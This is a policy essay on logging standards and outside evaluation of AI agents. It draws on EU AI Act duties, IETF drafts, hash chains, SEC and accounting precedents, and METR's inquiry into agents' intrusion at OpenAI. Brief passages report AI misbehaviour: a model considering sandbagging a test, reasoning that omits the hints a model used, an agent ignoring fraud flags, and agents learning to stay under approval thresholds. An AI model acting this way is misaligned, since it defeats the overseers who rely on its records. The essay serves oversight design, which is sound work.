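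Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The Act does not prescribe a format for these logs. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, explains that the logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system, let the provider monitor it after sale, and let the deployer monitor it in use.

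Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to decide which events to log to serve the three purposes.

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions. They must also keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The Article doesn't define a session or specify which fields a session log should have.

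These duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 law postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Paying suppliers' invoices is not in Annex III, so the purchasing agent would probably fall outside both Articles even then.

### The candidate formats

Two standards are meant to fill in the details of Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that refers to it. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one ties that content to the AI Act, so a company that follows the European standard can be presumed to comply with the law.

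Neither would give evaluators a common log. According to VDE's summary of an earlier draft, ISO/IEC 24970 covers when to log, what to record about errors and who may read the logs. Its treatment of errors is thorough and includes the failed operation, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. But it deliberately avoids a fixed schema and offers only a sample data structure that companies can adapt, so two providers could follow the standard and still produce logs that no single program could read.

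Software engineers have a more practical starting point in OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many companies already use to monitor their software. Its conventions for generative AI set standard names for details such as the model, the tool and the number of tokens. In the 2025 versions, which the project still marked as in development, recording the content of messages and tool calls was optional, partly because that content can be sensitive. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a research tool that can send its records to OpenTelemetry. The tool sorts records into the agent's own operations, its exchanges with the language model and its contact with outside systems. It has no field for human approvals, and it stores summaries of the arguments and results of the agent's operations. A summary of the supplier lookup might keep "approved, low risk" and drop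 the review flag.

The most detailed schemas come from drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Such drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them, and they create no legal duties. Two of them take opposite views on content:

- Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, would keep each tool's full input and output, and have places for prompts, reasoning, errors and cost.
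- Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, would forbid raw inputs and outputs in the log in order to protect privacy. The log would hold hashes instead. A hash is a short code computed from the data, which lets someone who has the original confirm that it matches but does not let anyone read it.

In Sharif's own example, a log of an agent transferring £500, an evaluator can see the amount, a clear result from a sanctions check and the name of the payment policy. The payment details appear only as a hash, so the evaluator can't see who received the money. In the invoice case, the database's response would also appear only as a hash, so an evaluator couldn't see the review flag unless the deployer had kept the original response elsewhere. The draft allows deployers to do that but does not require it.

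Sharif's draft handles timing well. It would require high-risk systems to log the agent's decision to pay before the payment, then add a second entry for the result. The draft is less reliable on the law and other standards. It gives the AI Act's old start date of August 2026 and wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems.

A third IETF draft, the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), focuses on who an agent is and what it may do. Zhao points out that its seven minimum fields include the action the agent requested but not the arguments that determine the action's effect. The log of a payment could therefore omit the payee.

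| Candidate | Status | Scope | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft as of September 2026 | AI systems of all kinds | No fixed schema |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft, awaiting approval in September 2026 | Logging under the EU AI Act | Provider's risk assessment determines which events to log |
| OpenTelemetry | AI conventions in development in 2025 | Monitoring of AI software | Content optional |
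| Verifiable Agent Conversation Records | IETF draft; February version expired in August 2026 | Full agent sessions, mainly coding | No dedicated entry for approvals |
| Agent Audit Trail | IETF draft of August 2026 | Agent actions and decisions | Hashes in place of content |
| AIMS | IETF working-group draft of September 2026 | Agent identity and permissions | Arguments not in minimum fields |
| AgentTrace | Research software, February 2026 | Running agents | Summaries; no approval field |

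The draft by Birkholz and colleagues is probably the best base for a log used to rate agents, because an evaluator can read what the agent read. It would need mandatory fields for the harness version, the person who authorised the task and any approvals, as well as Sharif's rule on recording decisions before payments. Its weakness is the amount of private and commercial information it would collect. Complete prompts and responses would also take up far more storage than hashes, which Sharif estimates would fill only 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year for an agent producing 10,000 records a day.

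### What a schema cannot settle

A schema can require a field for each event, but the European draft leaves it to the provider to decide, as part of its risk management, what counts as an event. A provider might reasonably log every payment and skip routine database lookups, since a lookup changes nothing. In the invoice case, that log would omit the lookup that returned the review flag.

Even a full log covers only what the agent encountered. The newer policy, with its $25,000 threshold, is missing from the log above because nobody gave it to the agent. An evaluator could read every line and conclude that the agent had followed the company's rules. To find the fault, the evaluator would have to ask the deployer for its current policies and compare them with the procedure in the log. Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that, for safety tests, evaluators should ask deployers which errors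 matter in their business, because deployers know this best.

Optional fields weaken a common schema in a less visible way. In the draft by Birkholz and colleagues, a tool call must include its name and input, but its time and the contents of messages are optional. Two logs could follow the schema even if only one contained the user's request. A law adopting such a format would also have to specify which optional fields become compulsory, and for which agents.

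Recorded reasoning is harder to interpret than any other field. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal things their actions don't. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 model considered deliberately underperforming on a test but then answered honestly, so the final answer showed no sign of the idea. But the text may not reflect what drove the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only about a quarter of the time. Some developers also encrypt the reasoning, so an evaluator can see only that the model reasoned. If the purchasing agent had written "supplier approved, safe to pay", the evaluator would have a clue to why it ignored the flag, but not an explanation. The tool responses and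 the payment itself are firmer evidence.

Finally, fields can go out of date quickly. Birkholz and colleagues wrote their schema largely with coding agents in mind. It has fields for code repositories and for the lines an agent changed in a file, which would not help record work on an invoice. Sharif's second version added a mandatory field for whether an entry was made before or after the action, because people who had built software on the first version found they needed it. Kirgis and colleagues want log formats to work together, but they see some value in the current variety, since settling on one format too early could lock in a poor one.

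A small set of required fields with a version number would help, as long as makers could add their own. The required fields could cover tool calls, responses and approvals, which are likely to matter for as long as agents use tools. But the newest behaviour, which evaluators most need to understand, might then appear first in the makers' own fields, which are the hardest to compare across products.

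## Whether the record is complete and who may read it

An evaluator could work out what went wrong with the $45,000 payment because the log was complete and accurate, and because the evaluator could read all of it. A logging schema guarantees none of this. The deployer usually keeps the log, and after a bad payment it may wish the log looked different. The evidence can fail in four ways:

| Failure | In the invoice case | What could expose it |
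|---|---|---|
| Omission: nobody recorded the event | The payment never entered the log | The bank's own records |
| Alteration: someone changed the record later | The deployer deleted the review flag once the fraud came to light | A hash chain, with its latest hash in outside hands |
| Selection: someone chose which true records to show | The evaluator received 200 clean runs, without this one | A full list of runs from which the evaluator picks |
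| No access: the evaluator can't see the record | The deployer withheld the supplier database's response as confidential | A report that names the missing evidence |

### How a hash chain exposes changes

Changing even one character of an entry changes its hash, the kind of short code that Sharif's draft would store in place of content. In a hash chain, the logging software computes each entry's hash from the text of that entry and the hash of the entry before it. With invented hashes, cut to four characters, part of the invoice log would look like this:

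```
entry 1   approved; low risk; procurement review: yes
          previous hash: none    hash: a41f
entry 2   $45,000; procurement approval: pending
          previous hash: a41f    hash: 7c09
entry 3   pay Consultancy A $45,000
          previous hash: 7c09    hash: e2b8
```

Suppose someone at the deployer later deletes "procurement review: yes" from entry 1. The evaluator recomputes the hash of the shortened entry and gets 93d0. Entry 2 still contains a41f, so the evaluator knows that somebody changed entry 1 after the software wrote entry 2.

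A more careful cheat would also recompute every later hash, producing a new chain with no mismatches. Any company that runs its own logging software can do this, and digital signatures don't prevent it if the company also holds the signing key.

An outside timestamp makes later changes to the log detectable. At 09:15 the software sends the latest hash, e2b8, to another organisation, which stores it with the time it arrived. Each hash depends on all the earlier ones, so e2b8 depends on every entry up to that moment. If the deployer rewrites entry 1 a month later, the new chain will end in a different hash from the one the other organisation holds. That organisation never has to read the log, so the deployer gives away no private information.

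Zhao calls a hash that another party holds in this way a checkpoint. In Zhao's email example, the firm signs and chains its log, but nobody outside the firm has a checkpoint, so the firm can rewrite the log. The interval between checkpoints also matters, because a deployer that sent its hashes only at midnight would have almost 15 hours to rewrite the record of a payment made at 09:14.

These checks can't detect an event that the software never logged. If the software had not logged the database's response, entry 2 would have been the first entry. Every hash would match, and the checkpoint would confirm that nobody had altered the log, even though it was incomplete.

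### Finding what the log leaves out

Financial auditors test separately whether the recorded events happened and whether the books include every event. Zhao applies this distinction to AI agents and argues that completeness requires every relevant action to enter an independent record that the agent does not write.

Banks keep records of payments, mail gateways record the emails that leave a company, cloud providers' bills show how much an agent used a model, and suppliers know what they received. The evaluator should compare these records with the log in both directions. If the bank has a payment that isn't in the log, this suggests that a log entry is missing. If the log has a payment that the bank doesn't, the payment may have failed, or someone may have invented it.

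Matching works best when the records share an identifier, such as the bank reference in the invoice log. Zhao describes one email for which three separately written records agree: the agent's log, the authorisation server's record of a person's approval, and the gateway's record of delivery four seconds later. The log entry for another email has no shared identifier, and the server's records for that hour disappeared when the firm moved its storage, so an auditor can't tell whether anyone approved that email.

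When both sets of records are digital, a computer can compare all of them. For checks that take more work, such as asking a supplier to confirm what it delivered, the evaluator can use a random sample.

Suppose that 0.5% of an agent's payment runs are missing from its log. The evaluator draws 500 payments at random from the bank's records and looks for each one in the log. Each payment has a 99.5% chance of being there, so the chance that all 500 are there is 0.995 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 8%. The chance of finding at least one missing run is therefore:

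1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 0.92

Raising this to 99% would take 919 checks. If only 0.1% of runs were missing, 500 checks would find at least one missing run about 39% of the time. If 500 checks find no missing runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most about 0.6% are missing.

The evaluator, not the deployer, has to draw the sample, and it has to come from the bank's records, because a sample drawn from the log can't reveal payments missing from the log. Sampling can show that a deployer regularly omits payments, but it will probably miss a single omission, even a disastrous one. If a deployer hid one payment out of 100,000, checking 500 at random would have a 0.5% chance of finding it. An evaluator who cares most about large losses should therefore check every large payment against the log and sample only the small ones.

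Some events leave no outside trace. An agent might open a confidential file and then do nothing with it, or pay from an account that the evaluator doesn't know exists. Zhao accepts that no comparison can rule out that an agent bypassed every recorded route.

A full list of runs also makes it harder for the deployer to choose which runs an evaluator sees. If the deployer sends out a separate hash for every run as it happens, an evaluator can later count the runs and ask for any of them. The deployer can still refuse, but it can't pretend the run never took place.

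Under Zhao's rules, one confirmed violation refutes a claim that an agent always followed a policy, however many other records are missing. Evidence supports the claim only if it covers every action, so a deployer with incomplete logs could not pass such an evaluation even if those logs showed no violations.

### An experiment in opening the data

A complete log in a common format does not create competition if only the evaluator that the developer hires can read it. US regulators faced the same problem with credit ratings after the 2008 financial crisis and responded by opening the data to other agencies.

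The problem concerned structured finance, in which a bank pools loans and sells securities that pay out from them. The bank or other firm arranging the deal hires a rating agency and gives it data about the loans. Other agencies could not see the data, so they were in no position to challenge a generous rating. In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, amended its Rule 17g-5 to change this. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019) describes the procedure, which took effect in June 2010:

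1. The hired agency lists each deal that it has begun to rate on a password-protected website, with the address of a second site that the arranger runs.
2. The arranger posts on its site everything it gives the hired agency, at the same time.
3. Any other registered agency can read both sites after filing a certificate with the SEC.

Jessica Kane, then head of the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings, explained the purpose in a speech, *The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings and NRSRO Regulation* (2020). She said that agencies nobody had hired would publish unsolicited ratings. These would give investors more opinions and might reveal where an arranger's payment had influenced the hired agency.

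*SEC Fix for Conflicts of Interest at Credit-Ratings Firms Has Failed*, the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that about ten years into the programme, the SEC searched its files in response to a public records request and found no unsolicited ratings made under it. Moody's, S&P, Fitch and Kroll each said they had never produced one. DBRS and Morningstar, which had recently merged, said they had produced none in 2019 and did not expect to produce any. An industry group also told the SEC that very few agencies had asked for access.

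The rule led to some public disagreement. By spring 2012, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Open Conflict*, Fitch had used it four times to dispute its rivals' views. In one case, Fitch argued that a mortgage deal had too little protection against losses to deserve the triple-A ratings from Standard & Poor's and DBRS. But it published this as a comment and did not rate the deal itself.

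National Mortgage News' *Unsolicited Ratings Encouraged More in Theory than in Practice* gives the reasons, mostly from two managing directors at Morningstar's rating business:

- An agency that looked at the data for nine deals had to agree to rate the tenth, and then to monitor that deal for the rest of its life, without pay.
- Much of the data was confidential, so the agency could not cite it in a published report.
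- The data consisted of answers to the hired agency's questions. An agency with a different method might need facts that nobody had asked for.

A public evidence standard for AI agents would help most by having the law determine what goes into the log, so that a rival evaluator would not depend on the questions the hired one asked. It could also help with confidentiality if it specified which parts of a log an evaluator may quote. It would not address pay, and an unpaid evaluator has little reason to read thousands of logs, even good ones.

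Opening the data also cost money. SEC staff estimated in the 2024 *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* that Rule 17g-5 would cost the industry about $14.1 million a year, with about 1,480 new deals annually. Most of that money would go toward posting updates on existing deals. The statement defends the rule partly as a deterrent, since an arranger may hesitate to press for an inflated rating if another agency could publish a lower one. This could work even if unsolicited ratings were rare, but the deterrent would be weak if none were ever published.

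Agencies did find other uses for the data. Morningstar used it mainly for a subscription service that tracked how deals performed, so paying customers made the work worthwhile. In her speech, Kane asked whether the SEC should let agencies use the data for commentaries. A similar permission might suit evaluators of AI agents. Without having to rate a whole product and monitor it for years, an evaluator could publicly warn that a purchasing agent ignores review flags.

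The SEC took a more open approach when it adopted Regulation AB II in 2014. Issuers of publicly registered securities backed by mortgages, car loans or car leases must file data on each loan in a standard, machine-readable format. Anyone can download the files, so an investor can analyse the loans without hiring a rating agency or becoming one. Under Rule 17g-5, by contrast, only a handful of agencies can see the information that the arranger gave to the agency it hired.

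Because the data is published, the SEC asks for only the first two digits of a mortgaged home's postal code, which makes borrowers harder to identify. The disclosure requirement doesn't apply to private placements, so an issuer can avoid it by selling only to large institutions. An evidence standard for AI agents would have a similar loophole if it covered products sold to the public but not those sold to businesses by private contract, which is how a company would probably buy a purchasing agent.

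Agent logs are also harder to make anonymous than loan data. An evaluator investigating fraud needs to know who received the money and what was on the invoice, but a public version would have to remove those details. Regulation AB II is therefore a better model for the format of agent logs than for access to them.

### Protecting secrets without hiding faults

Companies have good reasons to restrict access to logs. The invoice log could contain a supplier's bank details and the names of employees. The harness's instructions may be what a developer's competitors would most like to copy, and a thief could use a list of an agent's permissions to work out which accounts to attack.

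An evaluator may also need information from two companies that do not want to share it with each other. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish what the developer knows, such as how it built and tested the model, from what the deployer knows, such as operational logs and complaints. They want the law to require developers to give evaluators the information needed to assess a system in use. They cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data from an algorithmic system. When the state auditor asked for data, the agency failed to supply credible and complete data on time, which hampered the audits.

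Evaluators could analyse material in a secure room, physical or digital, with limits on what they copy and keep. One precedent is the "data vaults" of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers access to data from large online platforms. Kalkar and colleagues would add security checks on evaluators and their staff, and revoke the designation of any evaluator that mishandled secrets. A secure room would suit matching logs with bank records, because evaluators cannot compare the two if the payee is blanked out in either.

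Readers can't reproduce findings made in secure rooms, so they must take them on trust. Kalkar and colleagues want secrecy rules that don't let a company withhold necessary evidence or suppress important findings. Such rules would be hard to enforce if the company under evaluation ran the room and decided what could leave it.

They also propose to give different readers different versions of the report:

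| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| The company under evaluation and the body that oversees evaluators | The full report and record |
| A regulator or court, where the company has to fix something | The full report and record |
| Arbitrators and expert panels | The parts that bear on the dispute |
| Developer and deployer, where both supplied evidence | Findings on their own system, without the other's secrets |
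| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous results from many evaluations |
| The public | What the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits |

In the invoice case, the deployer would learn that its procedure was out of date, and the developer would learn that its agent ignores flags that the procedure doesn't mention. A buyer comparing two products would get only the public statement.

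This arrangement protects secrets well but would not support competing ratings, because a rival evaluator would see confidential evidence only if it joined a panel reviewing a disputed finding. The split between public evidence and private judgement would work only if every designated evaluator could get access to the secure room on the same security terms as the evaluator the company hired.

Companies and evaluators will still disagree about what an evaluation requires. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator write a plan before testing, stating its question, methods and the evidence it needs. The oversight body would check that the requests were proportionate. A company that objected would have to propose an alternative, and if the two sides could not agree, an independent arbitrator would make a binding decision. The Digital Services Act similarly lets platforms ask to amend a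 request for data if they suggest another way to meet it. For AI agents, the arbitrator would need short deadlines, or the developer might replace the model before the dispute ended.

If the evidence still doesn't arrive, Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding. The report would list separately what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess. Without this option, an evaluator who receives half a log may feel obliged to judge the product on that half, and a developer could improve its result by holding back the worst records. The finding works only if buyers see it, because a developer that could keep it confidential would lose nothing by withholding evidence and trying another evaluator.

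### Inside the laboratories

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much access a developer may grant when it wants outside help, and how much control it can keep. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI, along with a contractor from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the three had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in all.

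They received about 1,300 unredacted transcripts of agents' runs, including the models' written reasoning, and a file of 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data, which OpenAI supplied several times.

OpenAI selected the first transcripts, about 285 of them, by searching for signs of intrusion, and METR noted that the data was incomplete. For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler and broader search and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. METR then picked 100 messages at random from the message board and checked whether the agents that wrote them appeared in its transcripts. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant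 activity on the board. This is the same method as checking a payment log against a bank's records, except that OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the messages.

Three people could not read so much text in six days, so they relied on AI models to do most of the reading. The analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing, or about $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided as free credits for its own models. METR took no payment for the assessment, in line with its usual policy. An evaluator that had to buy the computing might not have been able to afford the work, and one that regularly relied on such credits would depend on the developer for its main research tool.

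Most runs would cost far less to check than these. Many of these transcripts ran to millions of tokens, while the invoice log fits on half a page. But the price suggests that a right to read logs may be of little use to a small evaluator when an incident involves more than a thousand agents.

OpenAI also kept considerable control over the inquiry. It set the dates that METR could examine, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The agreement excluded OpenAI's plans for repairs and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has separately said a full investigation, including the causes in a model's training, could take weeks or months.

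METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR also disclosed that it worried the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

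In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to embed evaluators who would see models before release, which would make this kind of access more routine. Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice. Embedded evaluators could observe a developer's work for longer than METR's six days, which should help them notice when the records they receive are incomplete.

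Kalkar and colleagues are wary of these plans because they think the tensions over publication threaten the evaluators' independence, and limits on time and information cast doubt on the quality of the results. They also fear that embedding will make it seem normal for developers to set the terms of outside evaluation. METR's agreement partly addresses the dispute over publication, since readers learned who controlled the redactions and whether anything important was missing. A stronger rule would let the developer object to releasing a particular secret but leave the decision to an arbitrator.

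Embedding evaluators also does little for competition. The evaluators a developer admits get deep access, but a rival evaluator that doubted their findings could check them only if the developer invited it too.

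## How much a common record settles

Even if every purchasing agent kept a complete log in one format that every evaluator could read, the evaluators would still have to decide what the logs meant. Supporters of splitting public evidence standards from private ratings hope that shared evidence would improve those judgements. The longest-running test of this hope comes from company accounts, and a less encouraging one comes from ratings of companies' social and environmental conduct.

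### Accounting already divides the work

The US Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, passed after the 1929 stock market crash, required companies that sell securities to the public to publish financial information. The 1934 Act also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has the authority to write accounting rules but has mostly relied on private bodies to do so. Since 1973, the main such body has been the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB).

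FASB decides how companies must report. Managers prepare the accounts, and an outside auditor paid by the company attests that the accounts follow the rules. Analysts, investors and rating agencies then judge the company. Two analysts can start from the same profit figure and recommend opposite trades, and investors have no official score they can use to decide which analyst is right.

Financial accounts involve more judgement than logs do. A bank has to estimate how many of its borrowers will default, and a more optimistic estimate raises its reported profit. A log entry for a tool call is closer to a receipt. But "outcome: completed" in the invoice log was a generous judgement. A schema should record such judgements separately from events, so that one party's opinion doesn't enter the evidence everyone uses.

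### What a common accounting standard changed

In 2005 the European Union began requiring listed companies to use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) in place of national rules. Many other countries made the same switch around that time. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) compared over 3,100 companies that had to switch, in 26 countries, with companies that did not yet have to.

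They looked mainly at liquidity, meaning how easily and cheaply investors can trade a share. Traders who fear that the other side knows more than they do demand a wider gap between buying and selling prices. Better accounts should reduce that fear. The gap narrowed by about 6% of its usual level before the switch, and total trading costs fell by about 3%.

These gains appeared only in countries where enforcement was strict and companies had reasons to be open. Oddly, companies that had adopted IFRS voluntarily years earlier also gained when it became compulsory, and they gained more than the companies that had to switch. Daske and colleagues suspected that many countries had tightened enforcement at the same time. They found no statistical support for another possible explanation, that investors could now compare the early adopters with rivals that used the same rules.

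Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, tested that suspicion. They asked securities regulators, accountants at PricewaterhouseCoopers and academics when each of 56 countries had substantially changed its enforcement, for example by creating a supervisory agency or by starting to review accounts proactively. They then compared four situations:

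| Situation | What happened to liquidity |
|---|---|
| IFRS and tighter enforcement together (Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, UK) | Rose by 18% to 23% |
| IFRS without tighter enforcement | Little change, even where the legal system was strong |
| Tighter enforcement without IFRS (Japan, 2005) | Rose significantly |
| Companies already using IFRS | Rose only where enforcement changed |

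They concluded that the change of standard was unlikely to be an important cause of the gains. This is strong evidence that a logging law would achieve little if nobody enforced it. If no one compares logs with bank records, a deployer can follow the schema perfectly while still leaving out the bad payments.

The IFRS evidence is weaker against common standards as such. Christensen, Hail and Leuz could not rule out that enforcement works only when good standards are already in place, or that other reforms, such as new audit rules, played a part. Japan and most of the countries that moved to IFRS already had detailed accounting standards of their own. A first common schema for AI agents could matter more than IFRS did, because agents have no such standard to replace and inspectors can't enforce a duty to record approvals until that duty exists.

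Liquidity is also an indirect measure. Cheaper trading suggests that investors trusted the accounts more, but it doesn't show that analysts or rating agencies made better judgments.

### The fight over stock options

Companies bound by a public evidence standard will try to shape it. Becker, Bischof and Daske (2021) describe in *IFRS* how political powers affect the adoption, writing and enforcement of accounting standards. The best-known American case concerned stock options, which give employees the right to buy company shares later at a fixed price.

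Under a rule from 1972, a company that granted options at the current share price usually recorded no expense for them. If it paid an engineer $100,000 in salary and options worth $50,000, its profit fell by only $100,000. In 1993 FASB proposed that companies estimate the value of the options and count it as an expense.

Many companies objected, especially in technology, where options were a large part of pay. They argued that the estimates would be unreliable and that lower reported profits would make it harder to raise money. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a non-binding resolution against the proposal, and a bill in Congress would have made FASB's standards subject to SEC approval. FASB retreated, issuing a standard in 1995 that encouraged companies to count the expense but let them disclose the cost in a note to the accounts instead. It made the expense compulsory only in 2004,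 after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

The objection about estimates had some merit, because nobody knows what a ten-year option will be worth. But recording no cost amounted to an estimate of zero, which was worse. The compromise at least let a diligent analyst find the figures and subtract them from profit.

Evaluators would have no such fallback if a field in an agent log were optional. If lobbying made it optional to record database lookups, the review flag could be missing from every evaluator's evidence, and even a diligent evaluator couldn't recover it. Companies could therefore gain more by lobbying over the schema than by influencing a single evaluator, since one change would affect every rating. Separating public standards from private ratings still leaves a risk that industry captures the public body, but moves that risk from the verdict to the list of fields, where fewer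 outsiders are likely to notice it.

### Lehman's Repo 105

Companies can also leave a rule as it stands and rearrange their behaviour to suit it. Before it collapsed in 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers did this with repurchase agreements, or repos. In an ordinary repo, a bank hands over bonds for cash and promises to buy them back soon. This is in effect a loan, so the bonds stay on its balance sheet and the debt appears beside them. Lehman used a variant called Repo 105:

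1. Shortly before the end of a quarter, Lehman handed over bonds worth at least $105 for every $100 of cash it received.
2. Because of the extra $5, it treated the deal as a sale under the accounting rules, and the bonds left its balance sheet.
3. It used the cash to pay off other debts, so it appeared to have fewer assets and less debt on the reporting date.
4. Soon after the quarter ended, it borrowed money again and bought the bonds back.

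Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, reported in 2010 that the bank had removed about $50 billion in this way at the end of its second quarter of 2008. This lowered its reported net leverage, a ratio of assets to the owners' capital, from 13.9 to 12.1. Lehman did not tell investors about the practice.

Competition among analysts was little help in Lehman's case, because they all saw the same misleading balance sheet. Those who trusted it would have thought Lehman safer than it was. Independent analysts can correct one another's mistakes in judgement, but not an error in the evidence they all rely on.

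A deployer could tailor an agent's conduct to a logging rule in much the same way. If the standard required a recorded approval for payments above $50,000, the harness could split a $90,000 invoice into two payments of $45,000. If the standard covered only the agent that a customer dealt with, that agent could pass risky work to another one. A developer that trained an agent to earn good ratings might unintentionally teach it to stay just below the threshold.

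Logs have one advantage over accounts, which is that they list events in order. Repo 105 worked because a balance sheet describes a single day. A full list of transactions would have shown the bonds leaving and returning, just as a log of all payments would show two transfers to one supplier a minute apart. An evidence standard should therefore require a record of individual events, not only totals or summaries.

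### Why ESG raters disagree

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings score companies on matters such as pollution, the treatment of workers and the independence of the board. Their main users are investors choosing which companies to own. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave to 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means that two sets of ratings move perfectly together and 0 means that they are unrelated. For credit ratings, the correlation is about 0.99.

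Rating shopping can't explain this, because the investors who use ESG ratings pay for them, and the rated companies do not. To find what does, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 common categories, such as water, corruption and product safety. They then divided the disagreement into three parts:

- **Scope** is what a rater counts. One agency includes lobbying and another leaves it out.
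- **Measurement** is how a rater assesses something that both count. One judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by the number of court cases that workers bring.
- **Weight** is how much each category matters in the final rating.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Data from 2017 gave similar results. Under a different statistical method, scope accounted for about as much as measurement, so the order of these two is less certain than the finding that weight contributes little.

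Some of the measurement gap came from disagreement about plain facts. Anyone can look up whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, yet the agencies' data on this correlated at only 0.59. A common record should remove most disagreement of this kind.

One pair of ratings gives a rough idea of what happens when raters share their data. The agency MSCI owned both the MSCI rating and an older one called KLD, and probably based them on very similar information. Measurement explained only 17% of the disagreement between these two, and scope explained 81%. In the other 14 pairs, measurement explained between 30% and 79%. Shared data may well reduce disagreement from measurement, though the two ratings could also agree because they came from one company with the same staff and habits. These percentages are shares of the disagreement, so they don't show that the two ratings were close.

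The raters' general impressions of a company also mattered. A company that scored well with an agency in one category tended to score well with that agency in the others, and this effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. Berg and colleagues suggest that it may arise because agencies assign analysts to companies rather than topics, so an analyst who thinks well of a company scores it higher in every category. An evaluator of AI agents could have the same problem if one team assessed everything from one developer. To reduce this risk, the evaluator could have different people assess fraud and cost, and hide the developer's name from them.

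### When more disclosure brings more disagreement

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, the opposite of what we would expect if raters disagreed for lack of facts. They studied 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016, using ratings from MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics on a scale of 0 to 100. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of each company's ratings, which was typically 12.3 points. When a company's disclosure rose by one standard deviation, disagreement about it rose by 1.4 points.

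The software company Workday is one example. After its sustainability report grew from 54 pages to 98, Thomson Reuters raised the company's environmental rating, MSCI lowered it and Sustainalytics left it unchanged.

The likely explanation is that raters treat missing information in the same way. If a company doesn't report injuries at work, raters may all assume the worst, or all assume the company is average. Once it publishes an injury rate, they have to decide whether that rate is good. If it also publishes deaths and lost working days, they can base their ratings on different figures.

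Companies that disclose more may differ from others in ways that also make raters disagree. To address this, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi looked at countries that made ESG disclosure compulsory, and found that disagreement rose there too. They advise caution about this test because much of the evidence comes from a few countries.

None of this directly tests a standardised log. The disclosure measure, from the data company Bloomberg, reflects how many items a company reported, not whether it reported them in the same form as other companies. A company could raise its score by reporting more items in a format no rival used. The researchers also couldn't see which figures each agency used, so they could not tell whether raters chose different figures or interpreted the same figure differently. A common schema could make a given figure comparable across companies, but raters could still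 prefer different figures.

Their results are also partly encouraging. Environmental and social disclosures drove the disagreement, while governance disclosures mostly did not. Investors have argued for decades about what counts as good governance and have largely settled it. Earlier research they cite found that companies with clearer and better financial reports are less likely to get different ratings from different credit agencies. Credit raters all try to predict whether a borrower will repay, and they eventually learn whether it did.

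A common log should help most when evaluators are predicting the same observable result, such as how often an agent will pay a fraudulent invoice. Judging whether an agent is "trustworthy" is much closer to assigning an ESG rating, and longer logs could give evaluators more to disagree about.

### Two evaluators, one log

Two hypothetical evaluators read the same log of 1,000 payments. In 30 cases the supplier database returned a review flag, and the agent paid 24 of those invoices without approval. Two of the 1,000 payments turned out to be fraudulent.

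Evaluator A measures fraud avoidance by the money that reached fraudsters and reports a failure rate of 0.2%. Evaluator B measures it by the flags the agent ignored and reports a rate of 80%. Neither misread the record, and their rates differ because A measured the harm that occurred while B measured how the agent behaves when harm is possible.

Now suppose that each evaluator converts its findings into points above or below the average agent, and that B also considers running costs:

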